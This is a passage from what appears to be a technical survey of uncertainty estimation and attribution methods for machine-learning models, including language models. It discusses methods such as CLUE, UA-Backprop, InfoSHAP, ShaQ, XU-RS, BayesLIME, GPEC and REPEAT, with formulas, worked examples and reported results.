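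The method's best score was 66.6, for Llama on questions about Wikipedia passages, where semantic entropy scored 47.6. It ranked first or second in most of the other tests. It can do much worse with fewer labels. For Mistral on research papers, reducing the labels from 256 to 64 lowered its score from about 60 to 38.3, below the 51.6 for semantic entropy, which needs no labels. The theory does not show that these three features account for most of the gap. Because the weights are fitted to correctness, the uncertainty estimate may reflect any cause of wrong answers, not only a lack of knowledge.

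Small models can also replace the members of an ensemble. Some systems already use small draft models to propose tokens that a large model then checks, which speeds up generation. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, train several drafts to imitate a large model, each on a different part of the data. If $q_k$ is the prediction of draft $k$, $\bar q$ the average of $K$ drafts and $p_T$ the average prediction of plausible versions of the large model, their estimate is

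$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_k \,\|\, \bar q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, p_T).$$

The first term measures disagreement among the drafts, and the second measures how far the drafts as a group are from the large model. A separately trained model approximates $p_T$.

With 3-billion-parameter draft models for Llama 3.1 8B, the estimation error was 0.204 for trained drafts and 0.327 for untrained ones. Training did not improve how well uncertainty ranked wrong answers above correct ones. The ranking was correct for 78.4% of pairs with trained drafts, 78.5% with untrained drafts, and 78.2% with TokUR, a method that repeatedly perturbs the large model. Training did reduce calibration error, from 0.076 to 0.058.

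It is unclear whether the method uses less compute than TokUR. One comparison in the paper puts it at 0.75 times TokUR's compute, and another puts it at 1.08 times. The second figure comes from comparing six runs of a 3-billion-parameter draft model and one run of an 8-billion-parameter model with three runs of the 8-billion-parameter model. With 1-billion-parameter draft models, the method used 0.58 times TokUR's compute and ranked 77.8% of pairs correctly.

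All these tests used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and models from the Llama 3 family. Park and colleagues computed the "true" uncertainty by adding random noise to the large model's weights, so a low error shows that the drafts reproduced the effects of that noise. They did not test rare or shifted inputs, where the drafts might inherit the large model's mistakes and all give the same wrong answers.

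### What a coverage guarantee leaves open

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. The software runs the classifier on labelled examples held out from training. It scores each example as one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, then finds the value that about 90% of the scores do not exceed. If this value is 0.8, the set for a new input includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2. When new inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, the sets contain the correct class at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, but the method does not provide intervals for attribution scores.

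The guarantee can also hold even if the method fails on every rare input. If 5% of cases are rare and their sets never contain the correct class, coverage of 94.7% on the rest still gives 90% overall. An unfamiliar input can also produce a small set. The blood-cell classifier may return a single cell type for a chest X-ray, but the guarantee does not apply to that input because the labelled examples included nothing like it.

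Setting a separate threshold for each group can guarantee 90% coverage within the group. But the user must identify the groups in advance, which is difficult when nobody knows where the training data were sparse. Each group also needs at least nine labelled examples, because with fewer, the prediction set must include every class to keep the guarantee. The 324 lung-cancer cases in the earlier dataset would be enough for one group, but dividing them by age, sex and smoking could leave some groups with fewer than nine.

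## Finding which parts of the input make a model uncertain

An uncertainty estimate is usually one number for the whole input, so a user who sees a high value does not know which part to check. An uncertainty attribution, like the one for the lung-cancer patient, divides that number among the features. In principle, any attribution method can do this if we replace the output $f(x)$ with an uncertainty estimate $U(x)$.

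Attribution scores for a model's uncertainty can differ greatly from those for its prediction. Suppose a classifier must choose between "cow" and "horse" for a photograph with a cow in one patch and a horse in another. The cow patch adds 3 to the difference between the logits and the horse patch subtracts 3, so the model gives each class 50%. For the probability of "cow", occlusion scores the patches 0.45 and −0.45. For the entropy, it scores both 0.50, because hiding either patch raises the probability of the other animal to 95%.

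The Shapley values for the entropy are zero for both patches. The model gives each class 50% whether both patches are visible or both are blank, so the entropy is 0.69 either way and there is no difference to divide between the patches. A model can be uncertain because the evidence conflicts or because there is none, and comparing the input with a blank image does not reveal the conflict. Some methods therefore compare the input with one on which the model is confident.

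### Masking can create uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty is especially hard to attribute by masking. Masking a patch makes the input unfamiliar, so a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should rise whatever the patch showed. Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 to the uncertainty about a photograph, but the black square that replaces it contributes 0.3. The occlusion score is then 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the patch appears to reduce uncertainty. This error grows as the estimator gets better at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

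A poor estimator can cause the opposite error. If a classifier confidently labels a masked photograph "crossword puzzle", the entropy falls, and the covered patches look like the source of the original uncertainty.

For example, the members of the ensemble for the two-column table agree on the row (1, 1), so there is no uncertainty to explain, but they disagree when the software sets one column to zero. Each column therefore gets a nonzero occlusion score for the variance of the outputs. The score is −0.5 if the starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, and −0.00005 if it was 0.01.

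A method can avoid this by changing the input only into other realistic inputs, using gradients at the original input, or adding information instead of removing it.

### Searching for a clearer version of the input

CLUE, which Antorán and others introduced in 2021, searches for a similar input on which the model is less uncertain. A generative model compresses the input into a short code, and the search adjusts the code until the decoded version has low uncertainty but still resembles the original. For a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, the result might be a clear 7 with a longer top bar. The attribution is the absolute difference between the original and the new image at each pixel, so the added part of the bar gets high scores. The generative model keeps the changes plausible, so the classifier never has to process an unrealistic input such as a black square.

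CLUE can change a pixel a lot without much effect on the uncertainty. Some pixels may differ from the original only because the generative model copies it imperfectly. CLUE also needs a generative model that works well near the input, which is hard to get when the input is rare.

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, keep the search but measure the effect of each pixel. Their method has four steps:

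1. Find a code $z^0$ whose decoded image resembles the original and belongs to the same predicted class, but has almost no entropy.
2. Find a second code $z$ whose decoded image matches the original as closely as possible.
3. Move in a straight line from $z^0$ to $z$ and decode each point into an image, so that the clear picture gradually turns into the uncertain one.
4. Add up how much each pixel's changes raise or lower the entropy along the way.

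If $\delta(\alpha)$ is the image at point $\alpha$ on this path, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\delta(\alpha))}{\partial \delta_i}\,\frac{d\delta_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

A short additional path corrects for the difference between the decoded image and the original. The scores add up to the entropy of the original minus that of the clear version. Since the clear version has almost no entropy, they account for nearly all the uncertainty. Integrated Gradients is the special case of a straight path between two images.

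To compare methods, Perez and colleagues blurred the pixels that ranked highest as sources of uncertainty and recorded the largest share of entropy that the blurring removed. The table gives that share at the 5% point of the test.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Smiles in portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, standard reference | 0.508 | 0.196 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients, confident reference | 0.872 | 0.431 | 0.176 |
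| Path through the generative model | 0.866 | 0.386 | 0.318 |
| CLUE | 0.289 | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| LIME | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

For images of digits and clothing, starting from a confident image was enough, and a straight path did slightly better than the generative one. The generative path helped with portraits, where a straight path between two faces is more likely to pass through unrealistic images.

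The test has the same weakness as masking. When Perez and colleagues blurred images very strongly, every method did worse because the images were too unlike the training data. They therefore tuned the blur strength for each task, so the figures in the table are best cases. The method also requires a generative model that can produce realistic images of the subject, although they found it need not be very accurate.

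### Working backwards from the uncertainty

Wang, Joshi and colleagues present UA-Backprop in *Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*. The method starts from the predictions of an ensemble or another set of sampled models. It divides the uncertainty first among the classes, then among each model's logits, and finally among the pixels. It uses neither masks nor a generative model.

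For epistemic uncertainty, the share of class $c$ is

$$-\bar p_c \ln \bar p_c + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,c} \ln p_{m,c},$$

where $p_{m,c}$ is the probability from model $m$ and $\bar p_c$ is the average over the $M$ models. Suppose one model gives "cow", "horse" and "sheep" probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. "Cow" and "horse" each get a share of 0.155, while "sheep" gets zero because the models agree on it. UA-Backprop then uses gradients to find the pixels that affect each logit. One backward pass through the models produces the whole map, whereas CLUE has to run a new search for every input.

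One method is to take the gradient of the uncertainty. In the two-column ensemble, the gradient of the variance is zero at (1, 1), where the variance is lowest, so both columns correctly get a score of zero. But for the same reason, the gradient can be tiny and noisy wherever the models nearly agree. UA-Backprop rescales the shares at each step to keep them from vanishing.

The rescaling also ensures that the pixel scores are never negative and always add up to the total uncertainty. Users therefore cannot tell from the scores whether a pixel made the model more certain, though they might want to know which parts of an image were clear.

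### Explaining predicted noise

Watson and others (2023) use Shapley values to divide changes in conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains once certain features are known. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues adapt this approach to numerical predictions in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*. In their version, InfoSHAP, one model predicts the outcome, a second predicts the size of the first model's errors, and the Shapley values explain the second model.

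Their own method needs only one network, which outputs both a prediction $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. Training minimises the average of

$$\ln \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $y$ is the correct value. For a single example with an error of 2, this loss is lowest when $\sigma^2 = 4$, so the network learns to output a large variance where its errors tend to be large. A developer can add the variance output to an existing network and then apply any standard attribution method to it.

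Iversen and colleagues built a table of 75 columns in which only five affected the amount of noise. An ideal attribution would rank those five highest in every row. With Shapley values on the variance output, the top five contained 85% of the correct columns on average when the noise followed a simple rule, and 70% when it followed a complex one. The figures were 59% and 49% for InfoSHAP, and 7% in both cases for CLUE, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

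This average understates how well CLUE does when the model is uncertain. CLUE's average scores ranked 85% of the noise columns in the top five for the 200 rows with the highest predicted uncertainty, but only 5% for 200 random rows. CLUE explains uncertainty by reducing it, and there is little to reduce when the model is already fairly sure.

The benchmark also favors methods that replace features, because its 75 columns are independent and a row with a few values taken from other rows looks like any other row. In real tables, replacing only one of two correlated columns would create the unfamiliar rows that cause problems elsewhere.

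Iversen and colleagues placed two handwritten digits in each image. The white digit set the mean of the target value, and the grey digit set its standard deviation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, assigned 94% of its total score for the variance to the grey digit. CLUE assigned it 43% and Integrated Gradients 38%. So attribution methods can give very different results for the same uncertainty estimate.

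Iversen and colleagues also added noise to the three highest-ranked columns and checked whether the predicted variance became a worse guide to the model's errors. On an aircraft control dataset with 13,750 rows, adding noise to the columns chosen by Shapley values on the variance output lowered the correlation between variance and squared error by 0.171. On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, no method's chosen columns changed the correlation by more than 0.004 on average. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of learning and explaining uncertainty from few examples. If the predicted variance was already barely related to the errors, even a perfect attribution could not have lowered the correlation much.

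The method explains only aleatoric uncertainty. In a region without training examples, the variance output is itself an extrapolation, and it may be low only because no training example there raised it.

### Finding the ambiguous words in a prompt

The uncertainty about a prompt may come from its wording, which the user can change. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, published a method for finding the ambiguous phrases. Their method, ShaQ, adds clarifications instead of removing text, so it does not create prompts with holes in them:

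1. A language model picks out the ambiguous phrases.
2. It writes three possible clarifications of each phrase.
3. It answers the question five times for every combination of clarifications.
4. It groups the answers by meaning, and the software calculates how much the entropy falls when each phrase becomes clear.

The value of clarifying a set of phrases $A$ is

$$v(A) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{c_A}\big[H(Y \mid x, c_A)\big],$$

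where $Y$ is the answer, $x$ is the prompt and $c_A$ is a choice of clarifications for the phrases in $A$. The Shapley values of this function divide the total reduction in entropy among the phrases.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a man in a suit who walks into a bank, and ask whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial institution or the side of a river. Suppose all four combinations are equally likely and the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial institution. The entropy is then 0.56. Clarifying one phrase reduces it by 0.22 on average, and then clarifying the other removes the remaining 0.35. Each phrase therefore has a Shapley value of 0.28. If we instead measured only the effect of clarifying each phrase last, both would get 0.35, and the total of 0.69 would exceed the original entropy.

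ShaQ generates the clarifications for each phrase independently, which can produce implausible combinations, such as a bank robber on a riverbank. This resembles replacing values in a table independently, although the result is still a grammatical prompt. The number of answers required also grows quickly, from 45 for two phrases to 405 for four.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the total score could separate ambiguous inputs from unambiguous ones. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ambiguous input scores higher than a randomly chosen unambiguous one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On AmbiEnt, a test of how two sentences relate, ShaQ reached 0.777 with GPT-5.4 mini, and the best competing method reached 0.593. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, ShaQ reached 0.658 with GPT-4, and the best competing method reached 0.609. With GPT-5.4 mini on AmbigQA, an earlier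 method that clarifies the whole question scored slightly higher than ShaQ (0.646 against 0.636).

These figures measure how well ShaQ detects ambiguity, but they are only indirect evidence that it finds the right words, because neither dataset provides correct scores for the ambiguous phrases. In a more direct test, a language model acted as a user and rewrote ambiguous questions using the scores. Entropy fell by 0.039 after an average of 5.5 word changes with ShaQ, compared with 0.033 after an average of 6.5 with semantic entropy, which gives one score for the whole question. ShaQ made the words to change somewhat easier to find, but the gain in certainty was small.

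A clear question, such as one about an obscure battle, may still have an uncertain answer. Clarifying the question would not reduce this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues treat the entropy that remains after clarification as a separate quantity, which ShaQ does not divide among the words. The model's answer can therefore be uncertain even when every phrase has a low score.

### A width for each answer

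*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana et al., 2026) attributes a measure of epistemic uncertainty to the tokens of a medical exam question. It uses a random-set classifier, which can assign probability to groups of answers as well as to single answers. For example, the classifier might give 0.1 to B alone, 0.1 to C alone and 0.8 to the group {B, C}, without specifying how to divide the 0.8 between B and C.

The probability of C is at least 0.1, if none of the shared 0.8 belongs to C, and at most 0.9, if all of it does. The difference between these limits, 0.8, is the credal width of C. In general, if $m(S)$ is the probability assigned to the group $S$, the width of answer $c$ is

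$$W_c = \sum_{S \ni c,\ |S| > 1} m(S).$$

To choose an answer, the software divides each group's probability equally among its members, so B and C each get 0.5. An ordinary classifier could output the same probabilities, but not the widths.

However, the width may not measure a lack of training data. The main part of the training loss depends only on the final answer probabilities, which can be identical for very different widths. For example, if all the probability goes to the group of four answers, each answer has a probability of 0.25 and a width of 1. If each answer separately gets 0.25, the probabilities are the same but every width is 0. A second part of the loss, with a weight of 0.1, rewards the classifier for giving high values to groups that contain the correct answer.

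The width of one answer can also change because of evidence about another. The network's raw outputs are often inconsistent, so the software sets negative values to zero and scales the rest down when they add up to more than 1. If {B, C} and {A} both have a value of 0.6, the total is 1.2 and the width of C is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Raising the value for A to 0.9 lowers the width of C to 0.4, although the value for {B, C} is still 0.6. The software scaled values down on more than 95% of the test questions in every version of the classifier. A token that provides evidence only about A can therefore get a high score for the uncertainty about C.

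### Which tokens affect the width

XU-RS calculates the scores with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs. The references are other exam questions from the training set. If $X$ contains the vectors for the tokens of the question and $B$ those of a reference, the contributions are

$$\mathbb{E}_{B,\alpha}\Big[(X - B) \odot \nabla W_c\big(B + \alpha(X - B)\big)\Big],$$

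where $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the width is 0.6 for the question and 0.2 on average for the references, the contributions should add up to 0.4. The method does not blank out any tokens, but it does run the model on mixtures of two questions, and a vector halfway between two words need not correspond to any word. It therefore only partly avoids unfamiliar inputs.

Each token has a long vector, so the software combines the contributions of the vector's entries into one score by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This removes the sign, so a token with a high score may have made the model either more or less certain.

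Achara and colleagues tested the scores on 100 questions from MedQA for each of two models. They set the vector of the top-ranked token to zero and measured the absolute change in the width. They did the same with 20 randomly chosen tokens and averaged the results. The table also gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on the full test set, first using the width and then using the probability of the chosen answer.

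| | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra change in width from the top token | 0.038 | 0.045 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.024 to 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.062 |
| Accuracy | 49.3% | 45.7% |
| AUROC, width | 0.634 | 0.598 |
| AUROC, answer probability | 0.680 | 0.671 |

The top token clearly had more effect than a random one, but the difference is small on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero vectors are unlike the inputs a language model is trained on, and they did badly in the earlier comparison by Hase and colleagues. Replacing the random tokens with zero vectors too should cancel any effect that is the same for every token. It does not cancel effects that depend on a token's position or role in the question, because the random tokens were not matched to the top token on either.

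For both models, a low answer probability predicted mistakes better than a large width did, as measured by AUROC. The width could still measure epistemic uncertainty, since a model can also be wrong for other reasons, but the experiments do not independently show that it reflects missing knowledge. Someone deciding which answers to check would do better with the answer probability.

### A stable ranking with the wrong values

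Developers often repeat an attribution with more samples and accept it if the ranking of the tokens stays the same, but this check can miss large errors. If the true contributions are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 and the method estimates 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the ranking is correct but the total is 0.35 instead of 0.7.

Achara and colleagues therefore add a completeness check, which compares the sum of the signed contributions to the measured difference in width between the question and the references. They tried this on four invented medical cases with three kinds of reference, and accepted a median gap of at most 0.01.

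| Reference | Agreement between rankings (1 is perfect) | Median gap in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 0.995 | 0.065 |
| The same case without a key test result | 1.000 | 0.014 |
| Vectors of zeros | 0.984 | 0.643 |

All three failed, even though the rankings hardly changed. With vectors of zeros, the gap was more than half of the largest possible width. Using Integrated Gradients with more points along each path and more precise arithmetic reduced the gap to at most about 0.00001 for the four references without the test result. This takes a lot of computation, and the final estimate for one case with 128 training questions as references used 73,216 gradient evaluations.

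Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, because errors in individual contributions can cancel.

### A reference that changes on the way

Expected Gradients can also explain the wrong difference, even when the calculation is accurate. The method subtracts one set of token vectors from another, so the question and the reference must have the same number of tokens. Software cuts longer references and pads shorter ones, then runs them with the original question's position numbers and padding settings. The model may respond differently to the altered reference than to the original.

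Achara and colleagues measured this on two versions of each of the four invented cases, one with a test result that distinguished between two likely diagnoses and one without it. They aligned the matching text as well as they could before adding padding. The table shows how much the test result changed the width, first with both versions processed normally and then with the fitted reference.

| Case | Normal reference | Fitted reference |
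|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.479 | +0.003 |
| 2 | −0.538 | −0.165 |
| 3 | −0.630 | −0.427 |
| 4 | −0.619 | −0.083 |

In the first case, the test result made the model much more certain, but almost all of this effect disappeared when the software fitted the reference to the question. The contributions added up to +0.003, so the attribution passed the completeness check, and a user would have received an accurate explanation of a tiny difference. Running the model on the reference before and after fitting reveals the problem and takes only two runs.

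The MedQA experiment used simple cutting and padding, and the paper reports these checks only for the invented cases. Its MedQA scores are therefore better evidence of which tokens matter than of how much each contributes.

The choice of reference also changed which words stood out. In the first case, the words of the test result received 2.1% of the total score when the references were training questions, less than an average stretch of text of the same length. They received 52.6% when the reference was the fitted version of the same case. Much of this increase is automatic, because tokens that are identical in the question and the reference score zero.

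Neither figure shows whether the model used the test result. Achara and colleagues later discovered that the order in which the text named the diagnostic tests always revealed the labelled answer, so a model could have ignored the result. They built a new dataset without this shortcut and decided to explain a model's widths only if it first learned the correct probabilities for each group of answers. The total error was about 0.12 on the training questions. On questions with unfamiliar wording it was about 0.43, above the limit of 0.20. No model passed, so they did not calculate any attributions for the new dataset.

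## How certain an attribution is, and when to withhold it

Attribution scores can be uncertain even when the prediction they explain is not. For the row (1, 1), the models $f$ and $g$ from the two-column example both return 1, so an ensemble of the two has no uncertainty in its prediction. But with masked columns set to zero, the score of $x_1$ is 1 for $f$ and 11 for $g$, and the score of $x_2$ is 0 for $f$ and −10 for $g$. Each score has a variance of 25 across the two models. These variances cancel in the prediction, which is the sum of the scores, because one score rises by as much as the other falls ($25 + 25 - 2 \times 25 = 0$).

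Averaging the models hides the conflict. Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues prove in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* that the Shapley values of an ensemble's average output are the averages of its members' Shapley values. Here the averages are 6 and −5, which describe neither model. Reporting a range of 1 to 11 would be more honest, but a range is only informative if the reader knows what varied to produce it. Here the model varied, but in other cases it is the random masks or the nearby inputs.

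### Too few random masks

LIME, RISE and Shapley sampling draw masks at random, so a second run gives somewhat different scores. The simplest way to measure this variation is to run the method many times and look at the spread of the scores. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Slack and others introduced in 2021, need only one run. They replace the linear fit in LIME and KernelSHAP with Bayesian linear regression, which returns a distribution for each coefficient instead of a single number.

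The distribution narrows as the number of masked copies grows, even if a linear model describes the classifier poorly. In the earlier example where either of two patches was enough, the equal-weight linear fit gave each patch a score of 0.4. With 100 random masks, ordinary regression theory gives a 95% interval of about 0.32 to 0.48. With 10,000 masks, the interval narrows to 0.39 to 0.41, but the linear fit still predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the full image.

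The interval shrinks to a single point for $f$ and $g$ because both models are exactly linear. BayesLIME would give a score of 1 for one model and 11 for the other, each with almost no stated uncertainty. Using more masks doesn't correct missingness bias either. If black squares push the prediction for every scan towards "healthy", more masks narrow the interval around the same distorted score.

Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, measured how much feature rankings changed when they repeated a method on the same input. On their scale, 0 means every run gave the same ranking, and random scores give a value close to 1.

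| Method | Diabetes data, 8 columns | Synthetic data, 100 columns |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| BayesLIME | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CXPlain | 0.55 | 0.07 |

BayesLIME produces uncertainty estimates, but its rankings were less stable than those of ordinary LIME. CXPlain, which trains a separate model to predict the scores, was among the less stable methods on the small table and the most stable on the large one. KernelSHAP showed the opposite pattern, and its scores on the synthetic data had a standard deviation of about $3 \times 10^{45}$, probably because the calculation broke down numerically.

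Madaan and colleagues found almost no correlation between the size of a score and its spread (0.13 and 0.01 on the two datasets), so higher scores were not noticeably more certain. Stability depended more on the input. About 69% of the diabetes patients they sampled had LIME explanations with near-zero uncertainty, compared with 28% of the synthetic rows. The average stability over a dataset is therefore a poor guide to the stability of a single explanation, and repeating the run on that input is safer.

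They also reduced the spread by making LIME's samples vary more widely in the features that matter most at the nearest point of the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other. On the diabetes data, the standard deviation of the top score fell from 0.011 to 0.0092. However, changing the sampling rule also changes what LIME estimates, so the new scores may be more repeatable without being more accurate.

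### Other models that fit the data

To measure the uncertainty that comes from the model, Shaikhina and colleagues train many versions of it from different starting weights and on different subsets of the training rows. They report the variance of each feature's score across the versions. On a census dataset for predicting income, this variance stabilized after about 60 versions.

An ensemble contains only models that the training procedure tends to produce. An ensemble for the two-column table would almost never include $g$, and the spread of its scores would depend on how widely the starting weights varied.

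In *But Are You Sure?*, Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) aim for intervals that contain, with high probability, the attribution score of the best possible model of a given type, meaning the one with the lowest expected error on new data. That model is unknown, but its training error should not be much higher than the lowest found. Suppose theory guarantees, with high probability, that every model's training error is within 0.02 of its expected error. If the lowest training error is 0.30, the best possible model has a training error of at most 0.34. The interval then runs from the lowest to the highest score among all models up to that limit. The software finds each end by training models for a mix of low error and an extreme score.

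This approach makes few assumptions but gives wide intervals, and it suits only fairly simple types of model. The alternatives start from a prior, which is a distribution over models chosen before seeing the data. If the software can draw models from the updated distribution, given the data, the middle 95% of their scores forms the interval. For neural networks this is rarely practical, so Marx and colleagues adapt conformal prediction and simulate how wrong an explanation usually is:

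1. Draw a model from the prior.
2. Use it to generate new labels for the real inputs.
3. Train a second model on these labels.
4. Record how far the second model's scores are from those of the model that generated the labels.

After many repetitions, the distance that about 95% of the results do not exceed becomes the margin around the real model's scores.

The researchers tested the methods on simulated tables with 100 rows and three columns, two of which had a correlation of 0.99. They generated the data from known linear models, so they could check how often the intervals contained the right score. The target was 95%.

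| Method | Intervals with the right score | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting the model 100 times | 51% | 0.25 |
| All models with low training error | 100% | 3.93 |
| Sampling from the updated distribution | 95% | 0.97 |
| Simulated errors (conformal) | 96% | 1.05 |

In the first row, an ensemble of refitted models gave narrow intervals that were wrong half of the time, apparently because the models shared an error. The models used ridge regression, which penalises large weights and therefore tends to split credit between two nearly identical columns even when only one matters.

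Coverage also depends on the prior. When the true models came from a distribution whose average differed from the prior's, coverage fell to 75% for sampling from the updated distribution and rose to 99% for the conformal method, whose intervals became slightly wider than necessary.

Marx and colleagues trained networks on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The conformal intervals for the pixel scores narrowed at each step and had almost no width at 10,000 images. They point out that the intervals' guarantees depend on the prior, and that a meaningful prior for a neural network is hard to choose.

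More data do not always make an attribution more certain. Suppose the two weights in the two-column table have independent standard normal priors. The 95% interval for the score of $x_1$ stays at −0.9 to 1.9 however many rows with equal columns the analyst adds, because those rows only determine the sum of the weights. The score of 11 for $g$ lies outside the interval because a weight that large is virtually impossible under the prior.

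These intervals also describe the best possible model rather than the one in use. That suits a scientist who wants to know what predicts a disease, but a patient who asks why a hospital's classifier flagged her scan needs an explanation of that classifier. Marx and colleagues also trained about 100 small models for each dataset, which would take too much computation with large language models.

### A winding decision boundary

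Even with a fixed model and unlimited masks, an explanation may not apply to a slightly different input. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, give the example of two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same diagnosis. If the decision boundary twists between them, cholesterol can be the top feature for one patient and sodium for the other.

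Their method, GPEC, measures how much the boundary winds. It samples points on the boundary and gives each pair a similarity of $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the shortest distance between the points along the boundary. With $\lambda = 1$, two points one unit apart on a straight boundary have a similarity of 0.37. If the boundary curves so that the path along it between them is three units long, the similarity is 0.05. For inputs that are not on the boundary, GPEC averages the similarity over pairs of boundary points and gives more weight to points near the inputs.

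A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for predicting an unknown function from known values nearby, then turns the similarities into an uncertainty. With one neighbour whose explanation is known, the variance is

$$1 - \frac{s^2}{1 + \sigma^2},$$

where $s$ is the similarity, scaled so that its maximum is 1, and $\sigma^2$ is the sampling noise in the neighbour's scores. For $s = 0.9$ and no noise, the variance is 0.19. For $s = 0.3$ it is 0.91. The noise can come from BayesSHAP or from repeated runs, so GPEC combines both kinds of uncertainty.

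The scores do not appear in this formula. The variance is the same whether the neighbour's explanation is similar or completely different, so GPEC measures how much explanations could vary given the shape of the boundary, not how much they do vary. It would also show nothing unusual about $f$ and $g$, because both would have straight boundaries if they were turned into classifiers with a cutoff at 0.5.

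To test GPEC, Hill and colleagues trained classifiers with increasing penalties for complexity, which should simplify the decision boundary. On a credit dataset, GPEC's average uncertainty estimate fell from 2.67 to 0.25, while BayesSHAP's hardly changed. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, GPEC's estimate moved only from 0.029 to 0.028. GPEC responds to complexity on tabular data, but the experiment doesn't show that explanations with a high GPEC value are worse. GPEC works only for classifiers, and sampling the boundary can take a lot of computation, although this is done only once per model.

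### Whether a pixel matters at all

Often a user only needs to know whether a pixel is important, not its exact score. If pixels above 2 count as important, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is certainly important, even though its score varies a lot. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2025) estimates this kind of certainty by running a stochastic attribution method ten times on the same image. In each run, a pixel counts as important if its score is above the average for that run's map. If this happens with probability $p$, the pixel's uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest, at 0.25, when $p = 0.5$.

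In practice they weight each pass by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map, instead of using the plain share of passes for $p$. A pixel that passes in all ten runs with 60% of the highest score therefore gets $p = 0.6$ and an uncertainty of 0.24, close to the maximum, although it was important every time. The distortion is small with RELAX, the attribution method they mainly used. In their example image, RELAX scores all lie between about 0.79 and 0.81, so a pixel that always passes has an uncertainty of at most 0.025. The distortion could be much larger with methods whose scores vary more.

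RELAX shows which pixels determine the internal representation that a network forms of an image before predicting a class.

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty was higher for satellite images than for everyday photographs, using networks trained on everyday photographs. REPEAT reached an AUROC of 1.000 for ResNet-50 and 0.973 for a vision transformer. The ordinary spread of RELAX scores had an AUROC of 0.000 for both networks, which means it separated the two sets perfectly but in the wrong direction, with scores varying less on the satellite images. A user who took a small spread as a sign of reliability would have trusted the explanations for satellite images more than those for photographs. However, satellite images are very different from everyday photographs, and detecting them doesn't show that the uncertainty is right for individual pixels.

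### Do explanations get worse on rare inputs?

Shaikhina and colleagues report that explanations are much poorer for out-of-distribution samples. They count a row from the ordinary test set as out-of-distribution if their ensemble disagreed unusually strongly or had unusually low confidence on it, so some of these rows may be ambiguous rather than rare. They tested five attribution methods on three tabular datasets, which cover income, reoffending and breast cancer. The next table shows the results for exact Shapley values on the income data.

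| | Other rows | Uncertain rows |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the scores across models | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Complexity (lower means fewer features share the credit) | 1.88 | 1.96 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness (higher is better) | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Only the variance changed much, and part of its increase is automatic. A prediction is the sum of its Shapley values and a baseline, so models that disagree strongly about a prediction must also disagree about some of the Shapley values or the baseline. Monotonicity, which measures whether the model's performance improves steadily as features are added back in order of importance, fell only slightly.

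The faithfulness figures are harder to interpret. They give the correlation between each feature's score and the change in the prediction when that feature is occluded. The correlation was about zero even for the rows on which the models agreed, so either the explanations were poor everywhere or the test could not detect good ones. In both cases, a drop from 0.00 to −0.01 is not evidence that rare inputs have worse explanations.

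### Selecting regions under distribution shift

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, studied images from outside the training distribution more directly. They began with greedy methods that explain a prediction by choosing a small set of image regions. They report that moving from familiar to shifted images reduced insertion and deletion scores by up to 40%. Insertion is the average probability of the class while the software reveals the regions from most to least important, so higher is better. Deletion is the same average while the software removes them, so lower is better.

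Their remedy adds a measure of uncertainty to the search:

1. Add random noise to the weights of the network. The noise is proportional to the spread of the weights in each layer, and stronger if the input's internal features are far from the average for the training data.
2. Measure how sensitive the output is to the activity in each layer, using the length of the gradient (its norm).
3. Repeat this several times and average the results, which gives one number per layer.
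4. Compare these numbers with those for training images, using the Mahalanobis distance.
5. Rescale the distances within the batch to run from 0 to 1, and subtract each from 1 to get a confidence.
6. Add the region that most improves a weighted sum of this confidence and three other scores, then repeat.

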